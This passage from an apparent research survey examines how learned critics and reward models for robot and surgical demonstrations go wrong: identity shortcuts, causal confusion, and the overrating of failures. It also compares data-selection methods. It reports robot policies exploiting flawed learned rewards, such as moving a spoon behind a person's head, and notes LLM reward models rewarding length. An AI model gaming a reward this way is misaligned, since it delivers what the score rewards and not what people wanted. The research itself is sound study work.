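A critic can fit inherited labels better by recognising the demonstrators than by judging quality. Such a critic in effect gives a new demonstrator the score of the known demonstrator they most resemble.

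The clearest evidence comes from surgery. JIGSAWS is a public dataset of eight surgeons using a surgical robot for suturing, knot-tying and needle-passing exercises. It labels each surgeon a novice, an intermediate or an expert based on their reported hours of robotic experience, and gives all their recordings the same label. Rezaei, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested twelve versions of a video classifier on this data in *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment...*. When they held out one trial from every surgeon, so that all eight also appeared in training, every version was 100% accurate on all three exercises. When they held out all the trials of one surgeon at a time, accuracy ranged from 75% to 97.3%.

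Rezaei and colleagues explain that a classifier can pass the easier test by identifying the surgeon and looking up the label, without learning anything about skill that applies to new people. An older study, *Machine Learning Approach for Skill Evaluation in Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (2016), used movement data and found that overall accuracy fell by 16% when the test surgeons were new.

Even the harder test provides little evidence about how well the classifiers would judge new people, because it includes only eight surgeons. Nine of the twelve versions scored about 75% or 87.5% on each exercise. A classifier would get these scores if it labelled every video from six or seven surgeons correctly and every video from the others wrongly. Calling everyone a novice would score about 50%, since four of the eight are novices.

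The other two classes have two surgeons each, so holding out an expert leaves one expert to learn from. *Video-based surgical skill assessment using 3D convolutional neural networks* (2019) argues that JIGSAWS is too limited for meaningful tests of this kind. Its classifier recognised most unseen novices in knot-tying but did poorly on unseen intermediates and experts. Robomimic has the same weakness, since Mandlekar and colleagues recruited two operators for each class.

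A rough calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose there are 20 visible habits unrelated to skill, and each person has each habit with probability one half. With k people in a good class and k in a bad class, the probability that a particular habit separates the classes perfectly is 2 × (1/2)^(2k).

| People per class | A particular habit separates the classes | At least one of 20 habits does |
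|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 93% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 4% |

More recordings from the same people don't change these odds. The true risk is higher, because a network can also combine several habits to recognise each person.

If each person belongs to only one class, training the network to discard all information about who is performing would also discard the information that separates the classes. It is safer to compare two recordings by the same person, since that person's identity can't explain why one is better. Labels that apply to whole operators, like those in JIGSAWS and Robomimic, never provide such pairs.

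### Causal confusion

A critic can learn the wrong cue even when all its training data comes from a single source. This problem, called causal confusion, occurs when a model relies on a feature that accompanies the label in the training data but isn't the reason for it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) studies it in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

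For each task, they took a policy trained on the true reward and made it act randomly between 0% and 100% of the time. They recorded 324 runs and used the true reward to label all 52,326 pairs of runs correctly. They trained a neural network to learn a reward from these labels, then trained a new policy to maximise that reward. They measured the learned reward's accuracy on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs.

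| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward | Success of policy trained on it | Success of policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score, so the fault was in the reward, not the policy training. In Feeding, most recorded runs approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the policy moved the spoon behind the person's head. In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun because fast rotation was slightly more common in high-reward states. Yet the same network correctly scored a run that reached the target above one in which the arm only folded up.

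Tien and colleagues then tested what makes the problem worse and found that irrelevant information was one factor. Reacher's observations include joint angles and velocities, which don't affect the true reward. Removing all the irrelevant features greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to how many remained. Removing irrelevant features didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading feature was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which does matter.

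Missing information was just as harmful. In a separate Feeding experiment, the policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward network received every relevant feature. Without information about the food, success fell to 4.0% because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy that maximised the true reward with the same limited observations still succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to perform the task.

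They also simulated four kinds of imperfect rater. One was prone to mistakes on close pairs, one gave slightly less weight to early steps, one skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The learned rewards' test accuracy stayed high, but the policies became much worse. The rater who made mistakes on close pairs got fewer than 3% of the labels wrong, and test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels.

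The experiments described earlier, in which critics tolerated far more random error, mostly tested them on data similar to their training data. Such tests can mislead, as Tien and colleagues showed by measuring the distance between learned and true rewards, ignoring differences that don't affect the best policy. The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels on the kind of runs used for training (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the behaviour that the policies produced (0.164 against 0.130).

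Policy training tests a critic more severely than a new demonstrator does, because training moves the policy towards whatever the reward overrates. A critic that only ranks human recordings isn't exposed to this optimisation, so its mistakes may be milder.

Labels of success and failure can mislead a critic in the same way. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis, describes a physical robot that pulled a book from a shelf in one of two ways, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the training data, each way usually appeared with a particular background colour, and the policy learned to rely on it. Demo-SCORE, a method that rates demonstrations with classifiers for failed and successful states, apparently attributed the failures to the stacked book instead of the background.

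### Separating quality from the cues that accompany it

A critic can learn that a cue is irrelevant if some of its training data breaks the link between the cue and quality. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid-world tasks to test this. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. An agent that goes straight to the goal stops there, so calm water predicts success, although stopping anywhere would calm the water. In another, the agent has to fetch a key that is usually yellow in training but can be any colour in the test.

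The IMPEC method builds a complete ranking of the selected trajectories, with ties allowed. It repeatedly selects the trajectory whose rank would most reduce uncertainty about the critic's weights, uses comparisons to find its place, and then derives a label for every ranked pair. Ranking 100 trajectories gives 4,950 labelled pairs but can take as few as about 525 comparisons.

On all six tasks, policies trained with IMPEC had higher average scores than policies trained with ordinary preference learning on the same number of comparisons. The gain was large on a task with lava to avoid (from 8.7 to 17.7) and small on the key task (from 10.6 to 11.5). The averages mainly reflect how many of the five training runs learned the wrong goal, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical evidence is fairly weak. With IMPEC, one mistaken comparison by a judge can put a trajectory in the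 wrong place in the ranking and mislabel many pairs. If one person made all the good demonstrations, even a perfect ranking couldn't fully separate that person's habits from quality.

Another option is to ask judges for their reasons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, simulated tasks in which a robot must handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube was always the same colour in training. The researchers swapped the colours for the test, so a critic that relied on colour would choose the wrong cube.

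Their method, ReCouPLe, represents each trajectory as a vector φ and the judge's reason, "the cube is larger", as a vector ψ. It splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ_reason = (φ·ψ/‖ψ‖²)ψ and φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

The critic's score is φ·θ, where θ represents the task instruction, so the score also splits into a part along ψ and a remainder. Training requires the part along ψ to account for the preference between two trajectories. In the version that worked best here, training also pushes the two trajectories' remainders towards equal scores, so that the remainders can't account for the preference.

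The network could still encode colour along ψ, but this is harder when the same reason has to explain choosing a red cube in one task and a blue cube in another. The table shows the share of pairs that critics ordered correctly from images in the picking task.

| Training data | Familiar colours | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from the picking task only | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| Comparisons from four tasks | 0.867 | 0.533 |
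| Four tasks plus reasons, with a simpler method | 0.867 | 0.807 |
| Four tasks plus reasons, with ReCouPLe | 0.980 | 0.960 |

The accuracy of 0.167 is far worse than guessing, so the first critic must have relied mainly on colour. Adding tasks in which the larger cube had the other colour was alone enough to raise accuracy to 0.533. Judges may not need to explain every choice. In a version with object positions instead of images, giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons raised accuracy on swapped colours from 0.54 to 0.78. But a program generated all the comparisons and reasons, and real judges may give incomplete reasons, or call a run smooth when they preferred it because it was fast.

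Reward models that score language models' answers have similar problems. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) names response length and stylistic bias as features that can affect the learned reward but don't make an answer better. If the preferred answers in the training data are usually longer, for example, the model can learn to reward length. The paper proposes separating these features from those that determine quality, so that padding an answer wouldn't raise its score.

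*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tested models on picking the odd one out of five foods. If four are always fruits in training, the rule "choose whatever isn't a fruit" works perfectly, but it fails when four are vegetables. Models trained on a single category often did no better than chance (20%) on the others. A method that also used unlabelled examples from the new category learned the correct rule. Unlabelled recordings of new demonstrators might help a quality critic in the same way, but this experiment involved only text.

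### New bodies and cameras

Good behaviour can look different on different robots. A long stick can push several blocks at once, while a short one may need several trips, so a critic shouldn't penalise the extra trips. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, studied a simulated task in which a short, medium or long stick or a gripper had to push three blocks into a zone. They trained critics on 200 videos from each of three bodies and tested them on 400 videos of the medium stick. They varied the quality of the videos by adding random actions to good policies.

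Mattson and colleagues started with XIRL, an existing method that matches up the stages of successful videos from different bodies, then rewards an agent for getting closer to the finished state. XIRL works poorly when some of the videos show failures, because failed attempts don't go through the same stages. The researchers tried adding two kinds of quality label. The first was pairwise comparisons, including some between different bodies. The second sorted the videos into 18 quality groups, so XIRL only had to match up videos of similar quality.

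| Training data | Method | Kendall's tau | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful videos only | XIRL | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Mixed videos | XIRL | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Mixed videos, about 600 group labels | XIRL within each group | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Mixed videos, 5,000 comparisons | Reward learned from comparisons | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Training with comparisons gave the best ranking of videos from the unseen body. Training with group labels gave a worse ranking than training without labels, but a much better policy. The policy from ordinary XIRL on mixed videos couldn't get even one block close to the zone. Policies trained with either kind of label did far better and performed similarly, though neither matched the policy from XIRL on successful videos. Mattson and colleagues suggest that ordinary XIRL learned to treat the end of any video as a success, since its reward also rose sharply at the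 end of a failed run.

This was a mild test of a new body, because the medium stick falls between two sticks in the training data. The labels also came from the true reward rather than people. More varied training data may help with larger changes. Robometer, trained on 21 types of robot, ranked attempts in unseen scenes with a tau of 0.64.

A new camera or room can change the image without changing the behaviour. Hwang and colleagues simulated this with background colours. In a pushing task, the preferred runs had a blue background and the others a grey one. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds, an ordinary critic trained on that task ordered 23% of pairs correctly, compared with 79% for the better version of ReCouPLe.

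### Why reward models overrate bad behaviour

Most public robot data shows successful behaviour, so reward models have few examples of what to penalise. Tian and colleagues tested three models that handle this differently. ReWind trains on successful videos and distorted copies of them, GVL prompts GPT-5 to score the frames, and Dopamine fine-tunes a vision-language model on automatically generated progress labels.

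Accuracy was highest for picking up and placing objects, at 72% to 77%, and lowest for tool use, at 52% to 62%. For turning objects and pouring, it was in the low or mid 60s. In one video, a robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some beside the plate. The scores from ReWind and GVL kept rising as the nuts fell.

Some of these errors may arise because Tian and colleagues ranked runs by adding up a model's scores for all the frames. If the score rises evenly from 0 to 1, a run of 100 frames totals about 50 and a run of 200 frames about 100. A slow run could therefore rank above a faster one just by lasting longer, unless all the videos in a comparison were equally long.

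Tian and colleagues then added written descriptions of common mistakes to GVL's prompt, which made little or no difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks with obvious mistakes, such as picking up the wrong object. For pouring and tool use, they also had to include a score for every moment of the failed run, which improved accuracy by about 10%.

Nobody had annotated the failures moment by moment, so Tian and colleagues had GVL score each pair of runs ten times and kept a set of scores whose totals agreed with the human judge's choice. This let them use one human comparison to select a dense label, although it didn't confirm that the score dropped at the right moment. The failure examples came from the same tasks as the test runs, so the gains show that a model can learn to recognise known kinds of mistake but don't show that it will notice new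 ones.

Tian and colleagues argue that people can judge these runs accurately without measurements of contact forces or sounds, in reply to the objection that robots lack such information and need it to judge quality. They also argue that, with only successful examples, it is extremely hard to estimate how often a critic will mistake bad behaviour for good. This is their reply to the objection that critics should estimate their own uncertainty, since nobody can collect every possible failure.

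Uncertainty estimates could still be useful alongside examples of failure. A critic could use the estimates to send unfamiliar runs to a person instead of scoring them, which would avoid either penalising every new style or overlooking every new kind of mistake.

### Whether quality is a single scale

So far, the critics have given each demonstration one score, which assumes that people can order demonstrations from worst to best. That isn't always possible. Suppose a judge compares demonstrations A, B and C on three criteria and prefers whichever wins on more of them:

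- **Speed:** A is best, then B, then C.
- **Care:** B is best, then C, then A.
- **Neatness:** C is best, then A, then B.

If a judge prefers demonstration A to B, B to C, and C to A, no method that gives each demonstration a single score can reproduce those preferences. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, so the critic would learn nothing from the comparisons, even though the judge made each one deliberately. Sorting demonstrations into good, okay and bad prevents such cycles, but only because the judge has to combine speed and care into one grade, without recording how much each counted.

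*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* gives a real example of the difficulty. A robot had to move toast onto a plate with a spatula. One run used the gripper's fingers instead, which is unhygienic, while another used the spatula but dropped the toast. Judges who could name their own criteria made 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs of runs, about five per pair, using 41 labels. There were probably fewer distinct criteria, since some labels may be synonyms. Each judgement took about half as long to collect as a single overall preference, because a judge could watch the two videos once and then answer several questions.

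On four physical tasks, policies trained this way outperformed the next-best method by an average of 38 percentage points. The advantage was less consistent in simulation when the comparison method received the same number of judgements. On a task of putting objects in containers, the success rate was 84% with several criteria and 79% with one overall preference, a difference well within the margin of error.

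Naming the criteria also helps to separate style from quality. Picking up toast with the fingers looks like a difference in style unless hygiene is one of the criteria. A critic can't distinguish the two from a single overall label. If it scores speed, care and hygiene separately, users can see which score changed and decide whether it matters to them.

Surgical assessors already use several criteria. The rubric for the cataract surgery data that Rezaei and colleagues also used combines ratings of six aspects of each video, including instrument handling and motion, into one score. For their classifier, they split this score into two classes at 3.8 out of 5, so the class labels don't show why a surgeon fell below the threshold.

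### What a fair test would look like

A fair test needs several demonstrators in each class. It should also hold out all the recordings of each test person, which *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* (2021), a review, calls the gold standard because it prevents methods from relying on features of particular surgeons. Judges should label each recording separately, without knowing who made it, so that they can rate a good operator's bad run as bad.

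In a test on new people, the number of people matters much more than the number of recordings. If the test consists of separate pairs, each with one skilled and one unskilled person, a critic that guesses will order every pair correctly half the time with one pair and about 3% of the time with five. But if the critic's errors on one person's demonstrations have a correlation of 0.3, 50 demonstrations from that person give only about as much information as three independent ones.

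The test should also vary style and quality separately. For example, every participant could approach the nut from both sides, and judges could then pick good and poor recordings of each approach. If the critic has only seen approaches from the left in training, the test can include these comparisons:

| Recordings compared | Expected from a quality critic | Expected from a critic that prefers the familiar style |
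|---|---|---|
| Same person and style, different quality | Prefers the better one | Close to guessing |
| Same person and quality, different style | No consistent preference | Prefers the left approach |
| Good right approach, poor left approach | Prefers the right approach | Prefers the left approach |
| Good left approach, poor right approach | Prefers the left approach | Prefers the left approach |

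The last comparison doesn't distinguish between the two critics. If the skilled operators in a dataset all happen to approach from the left, most of its pairs will be of this kind. Asking participants to perform badly on purpose would be an easy way to balance the data, but acted mistakes may not resemble real ones. Recording beginners before and after practice would provide real differences in skill within one person. The researcher would need to keep the lighting and camera the same, or the critic could use them to distinguish early recordings from late ones.

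To test whether a critic can rely on identity, researchers can shuffle the class labels among the training demonstrators, keeping one label per person, and retrain it. If the critic still predicts the shuffled labels well on new recordings from the same people, it must be recognising them, because those labels have little to do with skill. A similar result with the real labels would then be no evidence that the critic judges quality.

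New robot bodies and new kinds of failure need separate tests. To test a critic on a new body, the researcher should hold out one that isn't simply between two training bodies, such as the gripper in Mattson and colleagues' task. To test it on a new kind of failure, the researcher could remove every collision from the training data and then check whether the critic scores runs with collisions below similar runs without them. This test should also include good runs in an unfamiliar style, because a critic that gives low scores to everything unusual would otherwise pass.

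## Using the critic to select data and train policies

Selecting for high scores also selects for the critic's mistakes. Suppose a score is the true quality plus an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a researcher keeps the top-scoring half of the demonstrations, their quality is 0.56 above average and their scores are too high by 0.56. Keeping only the top 1% raises quality to 1.88 above average, but the error in the scores also grows to 1.88.

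Even a critic this poor is useful for selecting data from a fixed set of recordings, because it can make only a limited number of mistakes on them. Its mistakes matter somewhat more when it is used to weight the data, since a few overrated moments can dominate training. They matter most in reinforcement learning, because the policy can find overrated behaviour that appears in no recording, as with the Q*bert trick.

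### Selecting demonstrations without quality labels

A critic trained on human labels has to compete with methods that need none. One of these, ILEED, estimates demonstrators' expertise while training the policy. It performed worse than Learning to Discern in Kuhar and colleagues' test with familiar demonstrators.

DemInf, which Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, introduced, scores demonstrations by how well the state predicts the action. It estimates the mutual information

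I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

where H(A) is the uncertainty about the action before seeing the state S, and H(A|S) is what remains afterwards. If operators always move left in one state and right in another, equally common state, the mutual information is 1 bit. If they choose at random in both states, it is 0. It is also 0 if they always move left, because the state then makes no difference.

DemInf estimates this from a few hundred recordings by compressing states and short sequences of actions into a few numbers and comparing each moment with its nearest neighbours. A demonstration's score is the average over all its moments. Hejna and colleagues don't filter individual moments, because the score is lowest around the grasp, which is hard to predict but essential. They also warn that a long pause can score well because it is very predictable. An unusual but equally good style probably scores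 badly, since its actions differ from those of its neighbours.

On images from Robomimic's Can task, policies trained on the data DemInf selected did over 10% better than policies trained on all the data. On a physical robot putting a pen in a cup, where half the demonstrations contained deliberate mistakes, training on all the data did slightly better than training on the half DemInf selected. Training on a random half did much worse than either.

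*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates whether a demonstration helps a particular policy succeed. It first trains a policy on all the demonstrations, runs it repeatedly and marks each run as a success (+1) or a failure (−1). An influence function then uses the network's gradients to estimate how giving a demonstration slightly more weight would change the probability of the actions in each run. This avoids retraining the policy for every demonstration.

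For example, suppose more weight on one demonstration would raise the log-probability of two successful runs by 0.2 and 0.1, and that of a failed run by 0.4. Leaving out a constant, the demonstration's score is (0.2 + 0.1 − 0.4)/3 ≈ −0.03, so removing it should help, even if it looks clean. CUPID needs no labels on demonstrations, but it needs a robot that can safely run a mediocre policy and someone to mark each run as a success or failure.

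The power spectral density (PSD) metric of Sojib and colleagues takes the least compute. It applies a Fourier transform to the gripper's path and sums the power at all frequencies, and demonstrations with lower totals rank higher. They compared PSD with DemInf and CUPID on Robomimic and on the demonstrations from 15 non-experts, keeping half the data each time. The first two columns of success rates are for policies that receive robot and object positions, and the third averages over two tasks, two datasets and two kinds of input.

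| Selection | Robomimic Square | Non-experts' Square | Mean of eight settings | Time to rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 87% | 44% | 58% | none |
| Oracle | 85% | 73% | 72% | none |
| DemInf | 89% | 66% | 71% | 300 minutes |
| CUPID | 77% | 27% | 53% | 360 minutes |
| PSD | 90% | 79% | 74% | 10 seconds |

PSD slightly outperformed even the oracle, so a critic that reproduced the quality classes perfectly would not necessarily select the best training data.

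Sojib and colleagues also had five older adults teach a robot to open a microwave. Each recorded 15 to 20 demonstrations, which the researchers used to fine-tune a pretrained policy. The mean success rate was 15% after fine-tuning on all the data, 27% on the data DemInf selected and 38% on the data PSD selected. For one participant, however, PSD did much worse than DemInf (15% against 35%).

Unless the software rescales the spectrum in a way the formula omits, PSD mainly measures duration and the gripper's distance from the coordinate origin, not jitter, as Sojib and colleagues describe it. By Parseval's theorem, the total power over all frequencies is T × Σ‖x(t)‖², where x(t) is the gripper's position at step t and T is the number of steps. Shuffling the positions into a random order would make the motion extremely jerky without changing this total, while following the same path at half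 the speed would roughly quadruple it. Sojib and colleagues compared PSD with path length and jerk, but not with duration.

CUPID did poorly here but better in *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which combined 10 real demonstrations with 600 selected from a pool of 1,200 simulated ones. Over three tasks on a physical robot, with 40 trials per task, CUPID's selection led to 73.3% success, compared with 25.8% for both a random selection and the full pool. TUCO's method, which extends CUPID by avoiding demonstrations with redundant effects, reached 85.8%. For this experiment, both methods scored demonstrations by how much they supported ten recorded successes, so nobody had to run a new policy or collect failures.

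Zhu and colleagues didn't test DemInf or PSD on the physical robot. When they transferred demonstrations between two simulators, quality-based methods gave inconsistent results. A smooth simulated demonstration may be useless on a robot that behaves differently from the simulator, and CUPID can detect this because it measures the demonstration's effect on the target task. Quality is a better guide to usefulness when the demonstrations come from the same robot and setting as the final task.

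### When a few labels are worth buying

Duration alone is a strong baseline on Robomimic. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) measured how often various scores rank a better operator's Square demonstration above a worse operator's. The second column includes only the 30 demonstrations that lasted 200 to 240 steps, so that duration is a poor indicator of skill.

| Score | All 200 demonstrations | Similar lengths only |
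|---|---|---|
| Shorter duration | 0.936 | 0.407 |
| Smoother speed profile (SAL) | 0.898 | 0.480 |
| Shorter path | 0.931 | 0.887 |
| Lower jerk | 0.431 | 0.896 |

SAL, a published smoothness metric, mostly measured duration. Jerk, which measures abrupt changes in acceleration, appeared useless until Bassi controlled for duration, because moving slowly also reduces jerk. The figures in the second column are uncertain because they come from so few demonstrations, but the Can task showed the same reversal between SAL and jerk. A researcher who only needs to separate these operators can time the demonstrations instead of spending an hour or more on labelling.

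Labels become much more useful when the data includes failures. Bassi also used 3,900 machine-generated attempts at the Can task, of which 716 succeeded. All lasted 150 steps, so duration could not distinguish good attempts from bad ones. The table shows the success of a policy that outputs a mixture of possible actions and of a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise.

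| Attempts used for training | Mixture policy | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| 716 labelled successes | 89.2% | 54.4% |
| Random half | 36.0% | 11.6% |
| Half with the lowest jerk | 33.2% | 21.2% |
| Half preferred by TED | 24.0% | 9.2% |

TED, another smoothness metric, measures how far a movement departs from a smoothed version of itself. It tended to rank failures above successes. In the examples Bassi examined, successful robots made large, deliberate movements to grasp the can, while a failed one hovered in place, opening and closing its gripper. Selecting by jerk helped the diffusion policy but not the other policy, so a selection method that works for one policy may not work for another.

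Bedi's earlier audit, *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026), found a similar weakness in metrics computed only from actions. They could detect small disturbances but missed structural errors, meaning wrong steps in the task itself. Someone who watches the attempt before labeling it should catch most such errors.

However, detecting errors doesn't guarantee a better policy. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026) mixed 16 clean demonstrations with 64 in which the robot dropped a bowl, then used each of seven metrics to remove a quarter of the 80. The metric that best separated the two groups (0.804) led to a policy with 13.3% success, while one with a separation of 0.638 led to 90.0%. Bedi reports a rank correlation of −0.14 between separation and policy success. The published values give 0.07, but both figures are close to zero.

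This test is extreme because each metric kept 60 demonstrations, and even a perfect metric would have kept 44 in which the robot dropped the bowl. The results therefore depended heavily on which faulty demonstrations remained. They show that the cutoff matters as well as the ranking, but they provide little evidence about datasets where selection could remove most of the errors.

A small set of labels can show whether a simple metric is good enough. Suppose a judge compares 20 pairs of successful Square demonstrations, matched for length and drawn from as many operators as possible. This takes about four minutes of viewing if the videos play side by side. A metric no better than chance would match the judge on 15 or more pairs only 2% of the time, while a metric with a 90% chance of matching on each pair would do so 99% of the time. If the metric reaches 15, sorting the whole dataset by hand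 may add little. If it doesn't, the researcher has a reason to collect more labels and can use these 20 comparisons as the first training data.

If the robot can safely run the current policy, judging those runs may be a better use of time than sorting demonstrations, because it measures usefulness directly. Zhu and colleagues used 100 runs per policy in simulation, a third of the judgements needed to sort 300 demonstrations.

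### Weighting instead of discarding

Weighting avoids a sharp cutoff and can keep the good parts of a poor demonstration. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) proposed confidence-aware imitation learning (CAIL) in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*. CAIL gives each recorded state-action pair a weight β, called its confidence. It learns these weights from a ranking of a few whole trajectories, so nobody has to label them.

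CAIL builds on an algorithm that learns a policy and a reward function together by training a network to tell the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. An inner loss L_in measures the imitation of the weighted data. An outer loss L_out measures how well the learned reward reproduces the ranking. Each round has three steps, where θ stands for the parameters of the policy and the reward, and μ and α are step sizes:

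1. Try a training step with the current weights: θ′ = θ − μ∇L_in(θ, β).
2. Change the weights so that this step would have improved the ranking: β_new = β − α∇L_out(θ′).
3. Take the real training step with the new weights: θ_new = θ − μ∇L_in(θ, β_new).

The second step lowers any extra weight on a clumsy grasp that would make the reward rank a poor trajectory above a good one.

Zhang and colleagues gave CAIL a complete ranking of 5% of the trajectories. For Reacher, that was ten of the 200 trajectories, or 45 pairs. The outer loss sums over pairs, so it could also use coarse classes by leaving out pairs within a class. Sorting the ten trajectories into groups of three, three and four would still supply 33 pairs, but they didn't test this.

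CAIL had the highest average return in all four main tests, but its lead over the closest rival was clear only on Reacher (p = 0.000005) and a physical robot arm (p = 0.02). On Ant and a simulated arm, the lead could more easily have been chance (p = 0.14 and 0.10), though it was clear on Ant when the best demonstrations were removed from the data (p = 0.007). T-REX did poorly with the same rankings, perhaps because there were too few trajectories to learn a reward that works in new states. CAIL also learns from the unranked demonstrations, but it has to run the policy during training, which plain behavior cloning doesn't.

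A simpler approach is to train a critic first and use its scores to weight behaviour cloning. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for folding T-shirts, using a critic that predicts progress. It avoids the usual progress label, t/T, because some operators take far longer than others to flatten a shirt, so the same flat shirt could be labelled anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

Annotators marked where each stage began and ended. If picking up the shirt takes 10% of an average recording and flattening it takes 30%, the moment the shirt is flat gets a progress value of 0.4 in every recording. Within a stage, progress rises evenly with time. These labels are denser than one class per trajectory and contain no rankings.

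When training the policy, SARM looks at how much the predicted progress φ changes over the next short sequence of actions:

r = φ(t + Δ) − φ(t)

Action sequences with a negative r get a weight of 0, and those with r above a fixed threshold get 1. In between, the weight rises linearly from 0 at two standard deviations below the average r to 1 at two above it. If r averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a sequence with r = 0.01 gets a weight of 0.25, and one with r = 0.02 gets 0.5. When an operator misses a grip, backs off and tries again, the successful retry still gets a positive weight. But the backing off may get a weight of 0, and then the policy can't learn that part of the recovery.

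Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained policy on 200 hours of folding. The table shows successes in 12 trials after the longer of two training runs.

| Training data | Starting from a flat shirt | Starting from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 hours, equal weights | 1 | 0 |
| 20 hours of recordings under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| All data, weighted by ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
| All data, weighted by SARM | 10 | 8 |

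Selecting by duration helped with the flat shirt but not with the crumpled one. Weighting by ReWiND, a weaker critic, gave an intermediate result. Chen and colleagues had SARM's critic and ReWiND sort 36 robot attempts into success, partial success and failure. SARM's critic got 35 right and ReWiND got 27. These results suggest that a better critic leads to better weights, although a difference as large as 8 successes against 3 would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

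A quality critic couldn't simply replace the progress critic in this formula. A consistently smooth demonstration would have a steady high score, so r would stay near zero and the demonstration's actions would get only moderate weights. The weights would have to depend on the score itself, as they do in PAWS.

### Training a policy to maximise the score

*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) is the most informative test of a critic as a reward. It compares four ways of collecting failures for five tasks on a physical robot arm and uses the failures to adapt Robometer, which already combines progress labels with comparisons.

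| Source | How they made the failures | Trajectories per task |
|---|---|---|
| Guided robot | An operator moved the arm by hand, reset the objects and replayed the motion on camera | 5 |
| Policy runs | The pretrained policy π₀ attempted the task | 20 |
| Human video | A person did the task wrongly by hand | 20 |
| Simulation | A program altered a successful run in a copy of the scene | 30 |

The sources are ordered roughly from most to least expensive per trajectory. Each trajectory got one label for how much of the task the robot or person had completed, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The labels are sparse because each trajectory has only one, and coarse because there are only six possible values. For failures, the label applied only to the last frame and to comparisons with other trajectories. People assigned the labels except in simulation, where a program counted the milestones.

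To test the critics offline, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues had people label 250 runs, 50 per task, from two policies that had supplied none of the training data. With five trajectories per task, all four sources improved Robometer's ranking of these runs. Guided failures helped most, followed by human video, even though it showed hands instead of a robot. A second critic, GPT-4o with five labelled examples in its prompt, barely improved with any source.

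Adapting the critic on more data didn't always improve it. Ten policy runs per task were as useful as five guided failures, but with twenty, the critic ranked worse than it had before any adaptation. Simulated failures helped up to ten per task, but with 25 or more, the critic was again worse than the original. However, the number of training steps was proportional to the number of trajectories, so the decline could come from overtraining instead of the data. Realistic images made no difference with five simulated trajectories per task. With ten, the realistic version improved the critic while a version without textures made it worse than the original, although the two versions also used different simulators.

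The researchers then used the critics to improve π₀ with reinforcement learning on three of the tasks: removing a lid, pouring, and stacking cups. They left π₀'s weights unchanged and trained a small network to choose the random noise from which π₀ generates its movements. The reward combined the critic's progress score with a penalty of −1 per step until a person marked the attempt as successful. They evaluated each resulting policy in 20 trials.

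With the original Robometer, success averaged 40% over the three tasks. With the adapted critics, it averaged between 60% and 73.3%, with guided failures highest. The differences between sources are weak evidence. If two equally good policies were each tried 60 times, a gap at least as large as the one between 36 and 44 successes would appear about one time in six, even before allowing for variation between training runs.

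Much of the gap between the original and adapted critics comes from the cup task. There, π₀ succeeded in 45% of trials before any reinforcement learning and in only 5% after training with the original Robometer. The scene already contained some stacked cups, and the critic gave a progress score of about 0.5 before the robot had moved anything, so it was rewarding how the scene looked instead of what the robot did. The reward included the human success signal throughout, but this didn't prevent the drop. If training had left the policy at 45%, the original critic's average would have been 53.3%, much closer to the 60% of the weakest adapted critic.

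The other tasks show that a critic's scores on recorded runs are only loosely related to the performance of the policy trained with it. People scored one failed pouring attempt 0.4, but the original Robometer's score rose to 0.77 just because the cup moved. The critic adapted with simulated failures gave similar scores in that example, yet the policy trained with it succeeded in 60% of pouring trials, compared with 35% for the policy trained with the original critic.

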